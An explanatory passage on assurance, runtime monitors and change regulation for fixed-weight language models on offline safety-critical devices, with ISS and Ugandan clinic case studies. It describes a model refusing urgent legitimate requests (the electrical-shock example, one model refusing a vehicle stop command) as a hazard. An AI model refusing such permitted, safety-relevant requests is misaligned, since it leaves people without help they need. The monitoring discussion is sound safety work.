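# Language models on safety-critical edge devices that cannot be retrained: assurance and monitoring

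## What the setting is and why the model cannot be changed

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text, and repeats that step to produce answers, summaries or instructions. Its output depends on its weights (also called parameters), which are usually billions of numbers set by training. Most people use such models over the internet, on machines in a data centre whose owner can update the model at any time. Other models run on small local hardware, such as a phone, a vehicle's computer, a clinic's tablet or a spacecraft payload. If a wrong or late answer from that hardware can hurt somebody, its maker has to argue in advance that the device is safe enough, often when nobody on site can alter the model's weights.

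Such hardware is usually called an "edge device", a term with no settled definition. *Fog Computing Conceptual Model* (Iorga, Feldman and colleagues, 2018), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described edge computing as the layer of end devices and their users, with local computing on a sensor or a meter, for instance. It also noted that there was no consensus on how edge computing differs from related kinds of computing. The definition in *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) also covers servers near the source of the data. For safety, the narrow sense matters most, in which an edge device is a machine that runs the model on its own hardware, often without a network connection. Running the model locally keeps sensitive data in the building and removes the dependence on a remote service. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) points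 out that it also shifts responsibility for safety from the company that supplies the model towards the developer who deploys it.

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a safety-critical function as one whose "failure to operate or incorrect operation will directly result in a mishap" of catastrophic or critical severity. Catastrophic mishaps include death and permanent total disability. Critical ones include permanent partial disability and injuries that may put at least three people in hospital. Both kinds of failure matter for a language model, because a missing answer can hurt people as well as a false one.

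### An invented example: the maintenance handheld

A hypothetical but realistic example is a handheld device for technicians who work on electrical cabinets with the power still on. It has no network connection, and it stores the maintenance manuals and a language model with 3 billion weights at 4 bits each. Because the technician's hands and eyes are busy, they ask for the next step and the device reads it aloud.

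This device's output can be hazardous in four ways. It can give a wrong step, such as telling the technician to remove a cover before testing for voltage. It can give the right step but omit the warning, for example that a capacitor stays charged for five minutes after the supply is off. It can answer so late that the technician stops waiting and carries on from memory. It can also refuse to answer, for example by replying that it cannot advise on dangerous electrical work when the technician asks how to cut the supply after a colleague has had a shock. In the military standard's terms, the wrong step and the omitted warning are incorrect operation, while lateness and refusal are failures to operate.

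Late answers and refusals have both occurred in a test of voice-controlled driving. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tried 30 spoken commands with each of four commercial models in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns a driver's speech into vehicle commands. Some answers came back in under 0.1 seconds, others took many seconds, and one model refused an instruction to stop. These were not small models running on a local chip. The researchers, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, present the result as proof that such failures exist and do not estimate how often they would occur on the road.

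A handheld that only advises can still count as safety-critical. Its function arguably does not "directly" result in a mishap, because the technician makes the dangerous movement. But the Department of Defense has a wider category, the safety-critical item, for any hardware or software that analysis shows could contribute to a hazard of that severity. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, even if it only assists the user. The exclusion for user assistance covers only systems whose assistance is unrelated to safety.

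### Why the weights stay fixed

Fixed weights are model parameters that the operator cannot retrain or fine-tune once the device is in service. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of task-specific examples. Several obstacles prevent retraining and fine-tuning, and some are harder to remove than others.

The supplier often owns the weights. Feakins and colleagues explain that a car maker that builds a general-purpose model into a vehicle has no control over the training data or training decisions, whereas with earlier machine-learning components it could demand evidence about every stage from data collection to testing. Openly published weights ease the problem, since a deployer with the right licence may fine-tune the model before release. But nobody can edit the weights to correct just one fault. Feakins and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which fine-tuning on harmless-looking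 data had unintended consequences, so a maker who retrains the handheld's model to fix the capacitor warning has to check what else has changed.

Approval is a second obstacle, even for a deployer that owns everything, because assessors approve a particular version. The Department of Defense ties the risk of a test or fielding to "a specified hardware/software configuration" and requires the program to provide the configuration behind each formal risk acceptance, to be kept for the life of the system. Changing the weights creates a new configuration, while the existing test results come from the old one. The sector's rules determine how much new evidence a change requires.

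The lack of a connection is another obstacle to changing the model. An isolated device receives no updates and sends nothing back, so the manufacturer does not learn which answers were wrong. This obstacle disappears whenever the handheld returns to the depot, but it may never fully disappear for a spacecraft.

People tend to cite the operator's lack of computing power first, but it has become the weakest reason. Running a model requires its weights. Training it also requires, for each weight, a record of how to adjust it and usually two running averages. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per weight in total, or 48 gigabytes for 3 billion weights, compared with roughly 1.5 gigabytes for the compressed model. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls full fine-tuning impractical on most edge devices, but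 it also describes an alternative called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices beside them, which reduces the trainable parameters to 1–3% of the model or less. QLoRA does the same on top of 4-bit weights. The paper even recommends tuning on the device for systems that have no cloud connection.

LoRA still requires labelled data, meaning examples with the correct answer attached. The handheld could record every question and reply, but only a qualified person with the manual open can mark which replies were wrong, and the dangerous ones should be rare. The existing approval also would not cover the adapted model, because the assessor approved the model's outputs, and LoRA changes those even though it leaves the original weights as they were.

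### Replacing the whole file

The model can still be replaced, even though its weights cannot be retrained in the field. Replacement swaps the whole shipped build, which is the exact compressed model file together with the runtime, the software that loads the model and produces its output. A depot can install a new build by cable if the supplier has one, somebody has tested it and the approval extends to it. In practice, "cannot be changed" therefore means that the operator has to live with the current build's faults until the next build arrives. If technicians discover in March that the handheld omits the capacitor warning, and the next build comes in September, for six months they can change only what surrounds the model.

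In the system that Zhou and colleagues built, the moderation rules, thresholds and verification settings sit outside the model, in a configuration that the deployer controls. The deployer can revise them without retraining the model, and can replace the model without redesigning the checks. Checks that read a model's internal activations are harder to carry over to a new model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that some of these monitors degraded after routine model updates, although realigning them without new labels repaired every case that the study singled out for repair. Switching to a model from another family is a larger change than a routine update, so a depot that does this should expect to train such a monitor again.

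### From input to token

A monitor can only use numbers or words that exist at some point in the computation, so it helps to follow one token through it. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

Suppose the technician has asked how to open a panel, and the device has produced "Before opening the panel," so far. The runtime splits the question and this partial answer into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Each list passes through the model's few dozen layers, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one and from the lists for earlier tokens. The list a layer computes for a token is called a hidden state. According to *Grounding Probes* (2026), it has 2,048 entries in Qwen2.5 3B, a model the same size as the handheld's.

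The model uses its last hidden state to compute the logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have more than 100,000 entries. It converts the scores z into probabilities with the formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). With only three candidates, "isolate" at 4, "remove" at 3 and "check" at 1, the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The runtime then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. In this made-up example, a random draw would start the sentence with "remove" about one time in four, and the technician would hear no difference in tone.

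A post hoc monitor is a separate check, added after training, that scores inputs, outputs or internal signals and leaves the weights unchanged. It can attach at several points on this path. Zhou and colleagues place one check before the model, where it can reject a request, another on the reference documents that should support the answer, and a third on the finished answer before delivery. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that runs while the model generates its answer. At each token, it computes a few weighted sums of the model's hidden state, smooths the result over time and raises an alarm once the value passes a threshold. Because the model has already computed the hidden state, the monitor doesn't need a second run, and it can interrupt an answer partway through.

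The handheld runs a quantized version of the model its supplier trained, with the weights stored in fewer bits. Training usually leaves 16 bits per weight. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a conversion program typically divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scale factor for each block and rounds every weight to the nearest available step. Maliakkal and colleagues put a 7-billion-parameter model at about 13 gigabytes with 16 bits, 7 with 8 bits and 4 with 4 bits. The same arithmetic puts the handheld's model at about 6 gigabytes with 16 bits and 1.5 with 4 bits, plus the scale factors. *Cloud to Edge* (2026) describes one 4-bit scheme, Q4_K_M in the GGUF file format, as a practical standard for portable deployment. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026), an audit of monitors on small compressed models, notes that the rounding disturbs both the hidden states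 and the generated text. Test results for the 16-bit original therefore describe a slightly different model from the one on the handheld.

### Three access levels

A monitor's access level is what it may read. The table lists the three levels, with costs based on the comparison by Mittal and Mittal.

| Access level | What the monitor reads | An example of a check | Extra work on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
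| Text only | Question and answer | Generate several more answers and look for contradictions | One more model run per extra answer, plus the comparisons |
| Token probabilities | Logits, or probabilities computed from them | Average the model's margin of preference over the tokens of the answer | Almost none |
| Hidden states | The numbers inside one or more layers | Apply a weighted sum trained on correct and incorrect answers | Copying the numbers out |

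Text-only checks can use much less compute than the one in the table. A program can look up the step in the manual and compare the wording without another model run. This may be the only check likely to catch the omitted warning, because a missing sentence has no tokens to score.

Having the model file on an edge device does not guarantee all three levels of access, because the runtime also has to output the relevant numbers and the supplier has to permit their use. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* lists the file's physical exposure among the security risks, since whoever holds the device can try to copy the model or tamper with it. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats reading internal states as a method more for in-house teams with system access than for external validators. The handheld's maker might read hidden states while the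 independent assessor sees only text, in which case the two would be testing different things.

*Grounding Probes* describes a partial workaround in which a second model, an observer, processes the finished answer and the monitor reads the observer's hidden states. This requires access only to the original model's text. The final calculation takes under half a millisecond, but running the observer takes additional time, and on a handheld both models have to fit into memory together.

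### Misses, false alarms and the safety case

Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold that the designer chooses. The miss rate is the share of hazardous errors that the monitor lets through. If the handheld gives 20 hazardous answers in a test and the monitor passes 3, the miss rate is 15%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the monitor flags, so 50 alarms on 1,000 acceptable answers is a rate of 5%. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. In part of its tests, *AERIC* limited false alarms to at most 10% of the safe cases in a calibration set, then chose the threshold that missed the fewest unsafe cases within that limit.

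Researchers often report AUROC, which needs no threshold and is convenient for comparing monitors. It is the probability that a monitor scores a random bad output as riskier than a random good one, with 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for a perfect ranking. For example, if two bad outputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two good ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the bad output scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The technician cannot tell from AUROC alone how many wrong steps get through, because that depends on the threshold in the device.

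The device also needs a fallback, which is what it does when the monitor raises an alarm or the answer comes too late. The handheld, for example, might drop the model's answer and read the manual's own paragraph aloud. Staying silent would be simpler to build and might be enough when the model gives a wrong step, but it would leave the technician with an injured colleague without help, just as a refusal would.

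All of this goes into the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the handheld, the top claim might be that trained technicians can safely use it for a listed set of procedures on one type of cabinet, with a supporting claim and test results for each of the four hazardous outputs. Feakins and colleagues made such an argument for the hazard of delayed steering. They separated delay caused by the model's slowness from delay caused by behaviour that departs from the driver's intent, and found the available evidence incomplete for both. The handheld's maker has fewer options than they had, because the weights cannot change until the next build and there may be only text to monitor. These limits affect what the maker can claim about the device and what evidence can support those claims.

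## What regulations and software documentation say about changing and inspecting the model

Between two builds, the handheld's maker can change only what surrounds the model, such as the monitor or its threshold. Whether such a change needs permission depends on the sector. American medical regulators have written about this in detail, so a clinic is a better example here than an electrical cabinet. Suppose a clinic without a network connection has a tablet with the same 3-billion-weight model, and a nurse asks it whether a patient needs to go to hospital. A monitor scores each answer, and when the score passes the threshold, the tablet shows the clinic's referral protocol instead of the answer.

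The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. These rules do not cover some software that supports clinical decisions, but this section assumes that they cover the tablet.

### Locked algorithms

FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* defines a locked algorithm as one that always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. The paper's examples are look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers. An adaptive algorithm learns from data gathered in service, so the same scan might produce different results in March and June. The AI devices that FDA had authorised by 2019 were typically locked. Their makers could still update them manually, but an algorithm change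 beyond the original authorisation would probably need a new review.

A language model with fixed weights does not change with use, but it is not "locked" unless it also gives the same output each time it receives the same input. If the runtime draws tokens at random, a nurse can ask the same question twice and get two different answers. FDA observed in an executive summary on generative AI devices that makers may intend such products to give variable outputs for the same inputs.

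The tablet's maker can remove most of the variation by having the model always pick the most probable token, or by fixing the starting value of the random number generator. The same build on the same hardware should then give the same answer to the same text, which helps an assessor reproduce a test. This repeatability helps nurses less than it would with a look-up table, because two nurses will seldom type exactly the same question and the input also includes anything said earlier in the conversation.

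### The monitor is a risk control

Most medical devices that need FDA review reach the American market through a 510(k), a notification in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. High-risk devices need premarket approval instead. Low- or moderate-risk devices with no comparable device on sale can use a route called De Novo.

FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) is the guidance for software already cleared through a 510(k). According to the summary in the FDA discussion paper, a new submission may be necessary when a change creates or alters a risk of significant harm, alters the controls that prevent such harm, or significantly affects clinical functionality or performance. The law firm Sidley (2017) describes the test as a single flowchart that covers new or modified risks and new or modified risk controls.

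The tablet's monitor is a risk control because it is meant to stop dangerous advice from reaching the nurse, so replacing it or moving its threshold changes a risk control. Suppose the monitor caught 170 of 200 hazardous answers in the original tests, a miss rate of 15%, and flagged 5% of acceptable answers. After the maker lowers the threshold, the monitor catches 180 of the 200, a miss rate of 10%, but flags 9% of acceptable answers. The nurse now sees the fallback in place of acceptable answers nearly twice as often and may learn to ignore it. A regulator therefore has reason to review a threshold change even when the maker presents it as an improvement.

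There may be an exception when added controls only improve ones that were already sufficient. According to RegDesk, a vendor that writes about medical regulation, the guidance requires no new submission in that case. This would cover a maker who tightens a working monitor, but it would be little help to one who tightens it because nurses have reported dangerous answers getting through, since those reports suggest that the old control was not sufficient.

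The rule is broader for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplement unless an exception applies. If no submission is needed, the maker must still record the change in its quality system, the procedures that govern how it designs and produces devices.

This narrows an advantage that monitors seemed to have over the model. The deployer of Zhou and colleagues' system can change a threshold at any time, but in a medical device the same change could trigger regulatory requirements just as new weights would.

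### Changes that FDA approves in advance

A maker can list planned changes to a device in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which FDA reviews together with the device. The maker may then make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Congress gave FDA explicit authority over PCCPs in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what the plan should contain, and the current edition is from August 2025.

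In the 2024 edition, FDA asks for three linked documents:

- The Description of Modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should reach. For the tablet, one entry might be to retrain the monitor on newly reviewed answers and reset its threshold.
- The Modification Protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and distribute the update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand.
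- The Impact Assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will keep those risks under control.

FDA wants the plan to cover a few specific changes that the maker can verify and validate, and they must stay within the device's intended use. Improved performance from retraining on the same type of input may qualify, as may compatibility with other hardware or a newer operating system. A maker who expects to change the tablet's processor or runtime could therefore try to include that change.

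One of FDA's hypothetical examples is close to the threshold problem. Software in an intensive care unit analyses a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan requires a significant reduction in the false-alarm rate, while sensitivity, the share of real events the software catches (one minus the miss rate), must stay within a stated margin of the original device's value. Retraining that meets both conditions needs no new submission. In a second scenario, the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this. This requires a new submission because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

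The tablet's maker could write a similar plan for its monitor and leave the language model unchanged. The plan might set the baseline sensitivity at 85%, allow a loss of at most 2 percentage points and require fewer false alarms. The test set would have to be large, because with only 20 hazardous answers, one extra miss lowers the measured sensitivity by 5 points, more than the plan allows.

In another example from the guidance, an imaging system highlights possible cancers while the clinician watches, and its plan permits faster processing if sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly leaves unmarked) stay above set levels. The maker speeds up processing by 20% and meets the conditions, so it can release the update. The same arrangement could suit a tablet that answers too slowly. A faster runtime would count as a planned change if the maker reran the accuracy tests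 on the new build.

The maker must follow the plan's method as well as its goal. In one example, a ventilator maker retrains its software for a patient group named in the plan, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. FDA would require a new submission, even though the plan covers this change. The same could happen with the tablet if the doctors due to label the new answers became unavailable and the maker used another panel with different criteria. Departing from the plan generally puts the device in breach of the law, and FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission too.

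Updates are harder to distribute without a network. FDA asks whether a change will reach all devices uniformly or only some, how users will learn of it, and whether the maker can return to the previous version. Clinics that receive updates by cable will run different versions for a while, so the maker needs to know which monitor produced which record.

Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied AI-enabled devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most of their manufacturers do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs.

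### The 2026 paper on generative AI

The rules above developed around software that classifies scans and signals. On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper open for comments until 19 October. It is not draft guidance and changes no policy. FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to act on the paper's ideas. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the main guidance took years to follow FDA's 2019 paper. But the first PCCPs appeared in 2020, before Congress had legislated for them, so individual authorisations may again shape practice before any general rule does.

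The paper treats more than the weights as changeable. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the underlying model, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails, the logic that connects the parts, and the user interface. A guardrail is a rule or program that restricts what the system accepts or produces, so the tablet's monitor would be one. After changing any of the listed parts, the maker could repeat the tests from the original review and compare the scores.

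How much permission such a change should need is still open. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options, from documentation in the maker's quality system to FDA authorisation before release. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is one option in between, but Hall Render notes that changes to generative systems may be difficult to specify in advance. A monitor should be easier to plan for than a new language model because it produces one score, and a plan can set limits on its two error rates. A new model can change its wording, refusals and omissions all at once.

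The same paper would have manufacturers test something closer to the shipped build. According to Covington, FDA says clearly that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device and cannot rely on an evaluation of the foundation model, the general-purpose model inside it. For the tablet, the manufacturer would have to test the 4-bit file with its runtime, prompts and monitor in place, because results for the supplier's 16-bit original would not be enough.

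Innolitics, a consultancy that sells services to device makers, gives more detail on the proposed tests in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). They would cover false confidence, repeated runs and rephrased questions. Missing an emergency, sending everyone to the emergency department and refusing too much would all count as failures. These tests closely match the hazards of the maintenance handheld. A monitor that blocks every doubtful answer would do badly on the tests unless its fallback gave the nurse something usable.

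FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. In this kind of monitoring, people follow the device's performance over months, whereas a post hoc monitor checks each answer before the nurse reads it. Innolitics strongly favours the exchange, arguing that a study before release covers one version in one population, while monitoring in service catches failures nobody predicted. Innolitics also has a commercial reason to want cheaper market entry.

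Accepting weaker evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards looks least attractive for devices that send nothing back, such as the offline tablet. Possible monitoring methods include repeating the benchmark tests periodically, having independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and looking for drift, a gradual decline in performance. Because the build is fixed, repeating the original tests should mostly reproduce the original scores, even though the patients and their questions have changed. To see those changes, reviewers need records of real use, which stay on a tablet without a network until somebody collects them. A problem that begins the day after a collection visit could go unnoticed until the next one.

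Software could take over part of this review. Hall Render reports that FDA asks about "machine-based supervisory agents" and recognises that these would also need evaluation. Likewise, the maker of a small monitor on the tablet would need separate evidence of its miss rate and false-alarm rate before counting it as a safeguard.

Many device makers also depend on a supplier for the model. FDA asks how they should detect and assess updates by a foundation model's developer. It suggests a voluntary master file in which the developer could give FDA confidential information, such as training data sources, known failures and commitments about updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their submissions without seeing its contents. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. It could help a reviewer understand the tablet's model, but it would not give the device maker access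 to logits or hidden states.

There is little regulatory precedent. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, states that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics disagrees and names a product by UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc says its product converses with the patient while a fixed protocol makes the decisions and a clinician supervises. If that is the best example available, we can infer little from it about how FDA would treat a tablet whose advice comes from the model itself.

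### Vehicles, European law, aircraft and spacecraft

UN Regulation 156 governs vehicle software updates in countries that apply it. The manufacturer needs a certified management system for updates and has to assess, before each one, whether it affects any system that the authorities have approved. The regulation counts a change of configuration parameters as a software update, so a new monitor threshold qualifies even if the code stays the same. The manufacturer has to assess and record this update even if the monitor belongs only to a voice assistant that no approval covers, and may have to return to the approval authority if it belongs to an approved system such as the steering. The regulation covers the update process, while ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 deal with whether the resulting function is safe.

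Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". A change counts as one if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with those requirements, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. Replacing the tablet's monitor without having planned for it could therefore be a substantial modification if the system's accuracy or risk management depends on that monitor. Moving a threshold within a range covered by the original assessment should not be. This resembles a PCCP, in that the maker has more freedom to make changes later if it specifies them at the start. The Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under existing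 EU safety law.

Aviation and space have documents written specifically for machine learning. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, jointly drafted ED-324/ARP6983 as a process standard for aircraft and air traffic systems. The drafts concentrated on models that engineers train in advance on labelled examples and leave unchanged in operation. Fixed weights fit that scope, but language models fit it less well because most of their training consists of predicting the next word in unlabelled text. Under the drafts, engineers were also expected to define the range of conditions in which the model would work, which is much easier for a camera system that looks for runways than for a language model that answers pilots' free-form questions.

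The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) offers guidance in its machine-learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A. The requirements that a contract can impose are in ECSS standards. A team that puts a language model on a spacecraft can use the handbook to plan its tests, but following it would not amount to approval.

### What the runtime gives a monitor

A monitor also depends on what the runtime outputs, which differs sharply between open runtimes and the models that phone makers build into their operating systems.

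llama.cpp is an open-source runtime that loads a model file chosen by the developer. Its programming interface returns the generated tokens and the logits behind them. It can also return embeddings, which are vectors computed from the model's final hidden states, and it lets the developer's own code inspect intermediate results while the model runs. All three access levels are therefore within reach. The model also stays the same until somebody replaces the file, which makes it easier to keep the tested configuration and the deployed one identical.

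Apple's Foundation Models framework, released in 2025, lets applications use a language model built into the operating system. In the first version, an application received text or values in a structure defined by the developer, so a monitor could use only the output. Apple can replace the model through a system update. Apple warns developers in its documentation that an adapter, a small set of additional trained weights, works with only one version of the base model, so they must train a new one for each new version.

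Google's arrangement on Android is similar. Applications reach its Gemini Nano model through the ML Kit toolkit, and the AICore system service stores the model and manages its updates. The 2025 interface also returned generated text. Both companies revise these products often, so a maker needs to check the documentation for the exact version on its device.

On such a phone or tablet, an update may replace the model even if the application's developer never changes the weights. This is the supplier problem that FDA raises, except that the change comes through the operating system. A clinic could prevent it by blocking system updates, but it would also lose security fixes. A maker that ships its own model file avoids that choice but has to support the model and runtime itself.

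Being able to read the logits also does not mean they are useful. Measuring how often the handheld omits a warning from an answer that scores well requires running the device and checking its answers, because neither an approval nor a programming manual contains that information.

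## Reports from systems built to run on their own: a space station payload and an offline clinical tool

Some of these measurements come from people who have built and run such devices. One report describes a computer mounted outside the International Space Station, and another describes a laptop for clinics in Uganda. Both teams limited what the model could decide. The model on the station could change only one setting of another program, and the clinic laptop has a filter that blocks questions about drug doses before they reach the model.

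### ASTREA: advice on one number

IMAGIN-e is an experimental computer on the International Space Station that processes images of the Earth. According to Thales Alenia Space's *IMAGIN-e payload unlocks the potential of Space Edge Computing aboard the ISS* (2026), it launched in March 2024, and engineers test applications for it on the ground before uploading them. Its processor has 16 cores and no graphics chip or other accelerator. Only a passive heat pipe cools the processor, so a program has to keep the temperature below a limit by slowing cores or switching them off.

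*ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model advised that program. The model was a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.54 billion 4-bit weights, run with llama.cpp without fine-tuning. One core ran the model and the control software while an artificial workload kept the other 15 busy.

The temperature controller uses reinforcement learning, so it tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually favours those that earned more. *Autonomous Payload Thermal Control* (Mousist, 2023) describes the first version. Every five seconds, the controller reads how far the temperature is below the limit and how fast it is rising, then sets how many cores run and how many of those run fast. It earns more when more cores run fast, but reaching the temperature limit brings a penalty and ends the episode. Its algorithm, soft actor-critic, maximises the expected total of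 reward + α × entropy, where entropy measures how random the controller's choices are. The smaller α is, the more the controller repeats what has worked instead of experimenting.

The language model could change only α, in the following steps:

1. At the end of each episode, the controller puts a summary in a queue. It contains the number of control steps, how many of them came within 1°C of the limit, and the average rate of warming.
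2. A program collects these summaries for a fixed window, 60 minutes in the ground tests, and averages them.
3. The program inserts the averages and the current α into a prompt that also contains fixed rules. One rule is that short episodes, or little time near the limit, call for a higher α.
4. The model writes a one-line justification and then has to call a tool, a function that the surrounding program offers it. Three of the tools set α within a range (0.4 to 0.8, 0.2 to 0.4, or 0.05 to 0.2). Another keeps the current value, and the last resets it to 0.2.
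5. The new value goes into a second queue, which the controller checks at every step.

In one sample prompt, five episodes lasted only 5.6 steps on average, 0.7% of the steps were near the limit, and α was 0.56. In that case, the rules require the tool with the highest range.

The controller controls the cores directly and doesn't wait for the model. If the advice is late, it keeps using the old α, so delay matters much less than on the maintenance handheld, where the technician is waiting to read the model's answer. A wrong answer can still do damage, because a controller that experiments at the wrong moment will overheat the computer more often. In the 2023 work, Mousist wrote that a rigid cut-off, such as switching the processor off above a certain temperature, should protect the equipment while the controller learns. This cut-off depends on neither the controller nor the language model.

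### Eight-minute answers in a 90-minute orbit

In twelve timed prompts, the model took from about 40 seconds to more than 8 minutes to answer, depending on prompt length and what else was running on its core. A controller that acts every five seconds makes nearly 100 decisions in eight minutes. Mousist concluded that the model could not have controlled the temperature directly in this configuration, though he noted that confining it to one core contributed to the delay.

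He compared the advised controller with the same controller using the algorithm's built-in method of adjusting α. The table shows the average number of times the temperature crossed the limit, with standard deviations, and the average episode length in control steps.

| Test | Crossings, controller alone | Crossings, with the model | Episode length, controller alone | Episode length, with the model |
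|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, first 4 hours | 39 ± 9 | 16 ± 2 | 47 | 79 |
| Ground, 24 hours | 89 ± 21 | 51 ± 4 | 135 | 142 |
| Orbit, 15-minute window | 66 ± 24 | 82 ± 33 | 450 | 364 |
| Orbit, 90-minute window | 66 ± 24 | 22 ± 9 | 450 | 1,555 |

On the ground, episodes became much longer after the model's first change to α. The unadvised controller improved more gradually, and the difference in episode length shrank to about 5% over 24 hours. The advised controller still crossed the limit less often. Processor use was almost the same with and without advice. The laboratory's temperature changed slowly, so the advice still fitted the conditions when it arrived.

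The space station orbits the Earth every 90 minutes, spending about 45 minutes in sunlight and 45 in shadow. For the first orbital test, in September 2025, Mousist shortened the window to 15 minutes. An answer could take up to 8 more minutes, so a recommendation could rest partly on data 23 minutes old, about half the length of a sunlit phase. Advice to experiment that was based on readings taken in shadow might arrive just as the computer entered sunlight. In this test, the limit crossings increased and processor use fell from 40% to 23%.

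Mousist then extended the window to 90 minutes, so that each window covered a whole orbit. The model was no faster, but its advice still applied because one orbit is much like the next. Limit crossings fell to a third of the baseline, and processor use rose to 48%.

Mousist does not state how many runs these averages cover. The means and standard deviations of the crossings are consistent with three runs per condition, and both orbital comparisons use the same baseline figures. With three runs per condition, the rise from 66 to 82 would be smaller than its standard error of about 24, so chance could easily explain it. The mismatch with the orbit could plausibly explain a bad result, but these numbers do not establish that the result was bad. The fall from 66 to 22 would be nearly three standard errors, which is stronger evidence, though it would still come from only six runs.

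The weights of ASTREA's language model and the rules in its prompt were fixed, but its controller kept learning. The controller had started training in a simulation, and in the 2023 ground tests it needed about 30 episodes to adjust to the real circuit board. Mousist expected it to have to adjust again in space. ASTREA as a whole was therefore adaptive in FDA's terms, and the same α might have a different effect a month after an assessor had tested it.

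### Aletheia: a diagnosis tool with no connected mode

*Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that suggests a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Before releasing the tool, the team at Soroti University in Uganda fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 27,000 examples covering 50 conditions, with an emphasis on diseases common in East Africa. They then compressed the model to a 1.93 GB file that runs on a laptop with 8 GB of memory and no graphics processor.

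A consultation has three stages. Aletheia first asks follow-up questions and shows a provisional list of conditions, then recommends medical tests. It offers a likely diagnosis and options for managing it only after the clinician enters the test results. Each stage takes 40 to 60 seconds, so all three take two to three minutes. A clinical officer in the district may see 80 to 120 patients a day, with less than five minutes for each.

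The team reduced the delay by running llama.cpp with fewer threads. On a processor with four physical cores that appear to software as eight, the obvious setting of eight threads was the slowest, and using four cut one stage from 79 to 46 seconds. The installer now tries several settings on each machine and keeps the fastest.

A script downloads the model once during installation. After that, Aletheia never opens an outbound connection, and it has no code that could upload or report anything. The installation script checks that the file has the right length and begins with the right format marker, which catches an interrupted download but not a file of the same length with altered weights.

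Aletheia does not handle model updates, rollback or usage reporting, which Walusimbi and colleagues leave as questions for a later deployment at several sites. A clinic could presumably copy in a new model file by hand, but Aletheia has no way to restore the old one if the new one performed worse. In *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose making a spacecraft's model a static file that engineers can version, verify and roll back like other flight software. They identify each file by cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if the contents do. They base the proposal on ground tests and have not tried it in flight.

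### What ten cases and 21 probes tested

Walusimbi and colleagues tested the same 4-bit file that clinics would receive on ten cases, one from each of ten categories. The model ranked the correct diagnosis first in eight cases (95% confidence interval 49.0% to 94.3%) and in the top three in all ten (72.2% to 100%). The team wrote the test cases from the same templates as most of the training examples, so real patients may be harder to diagnose.

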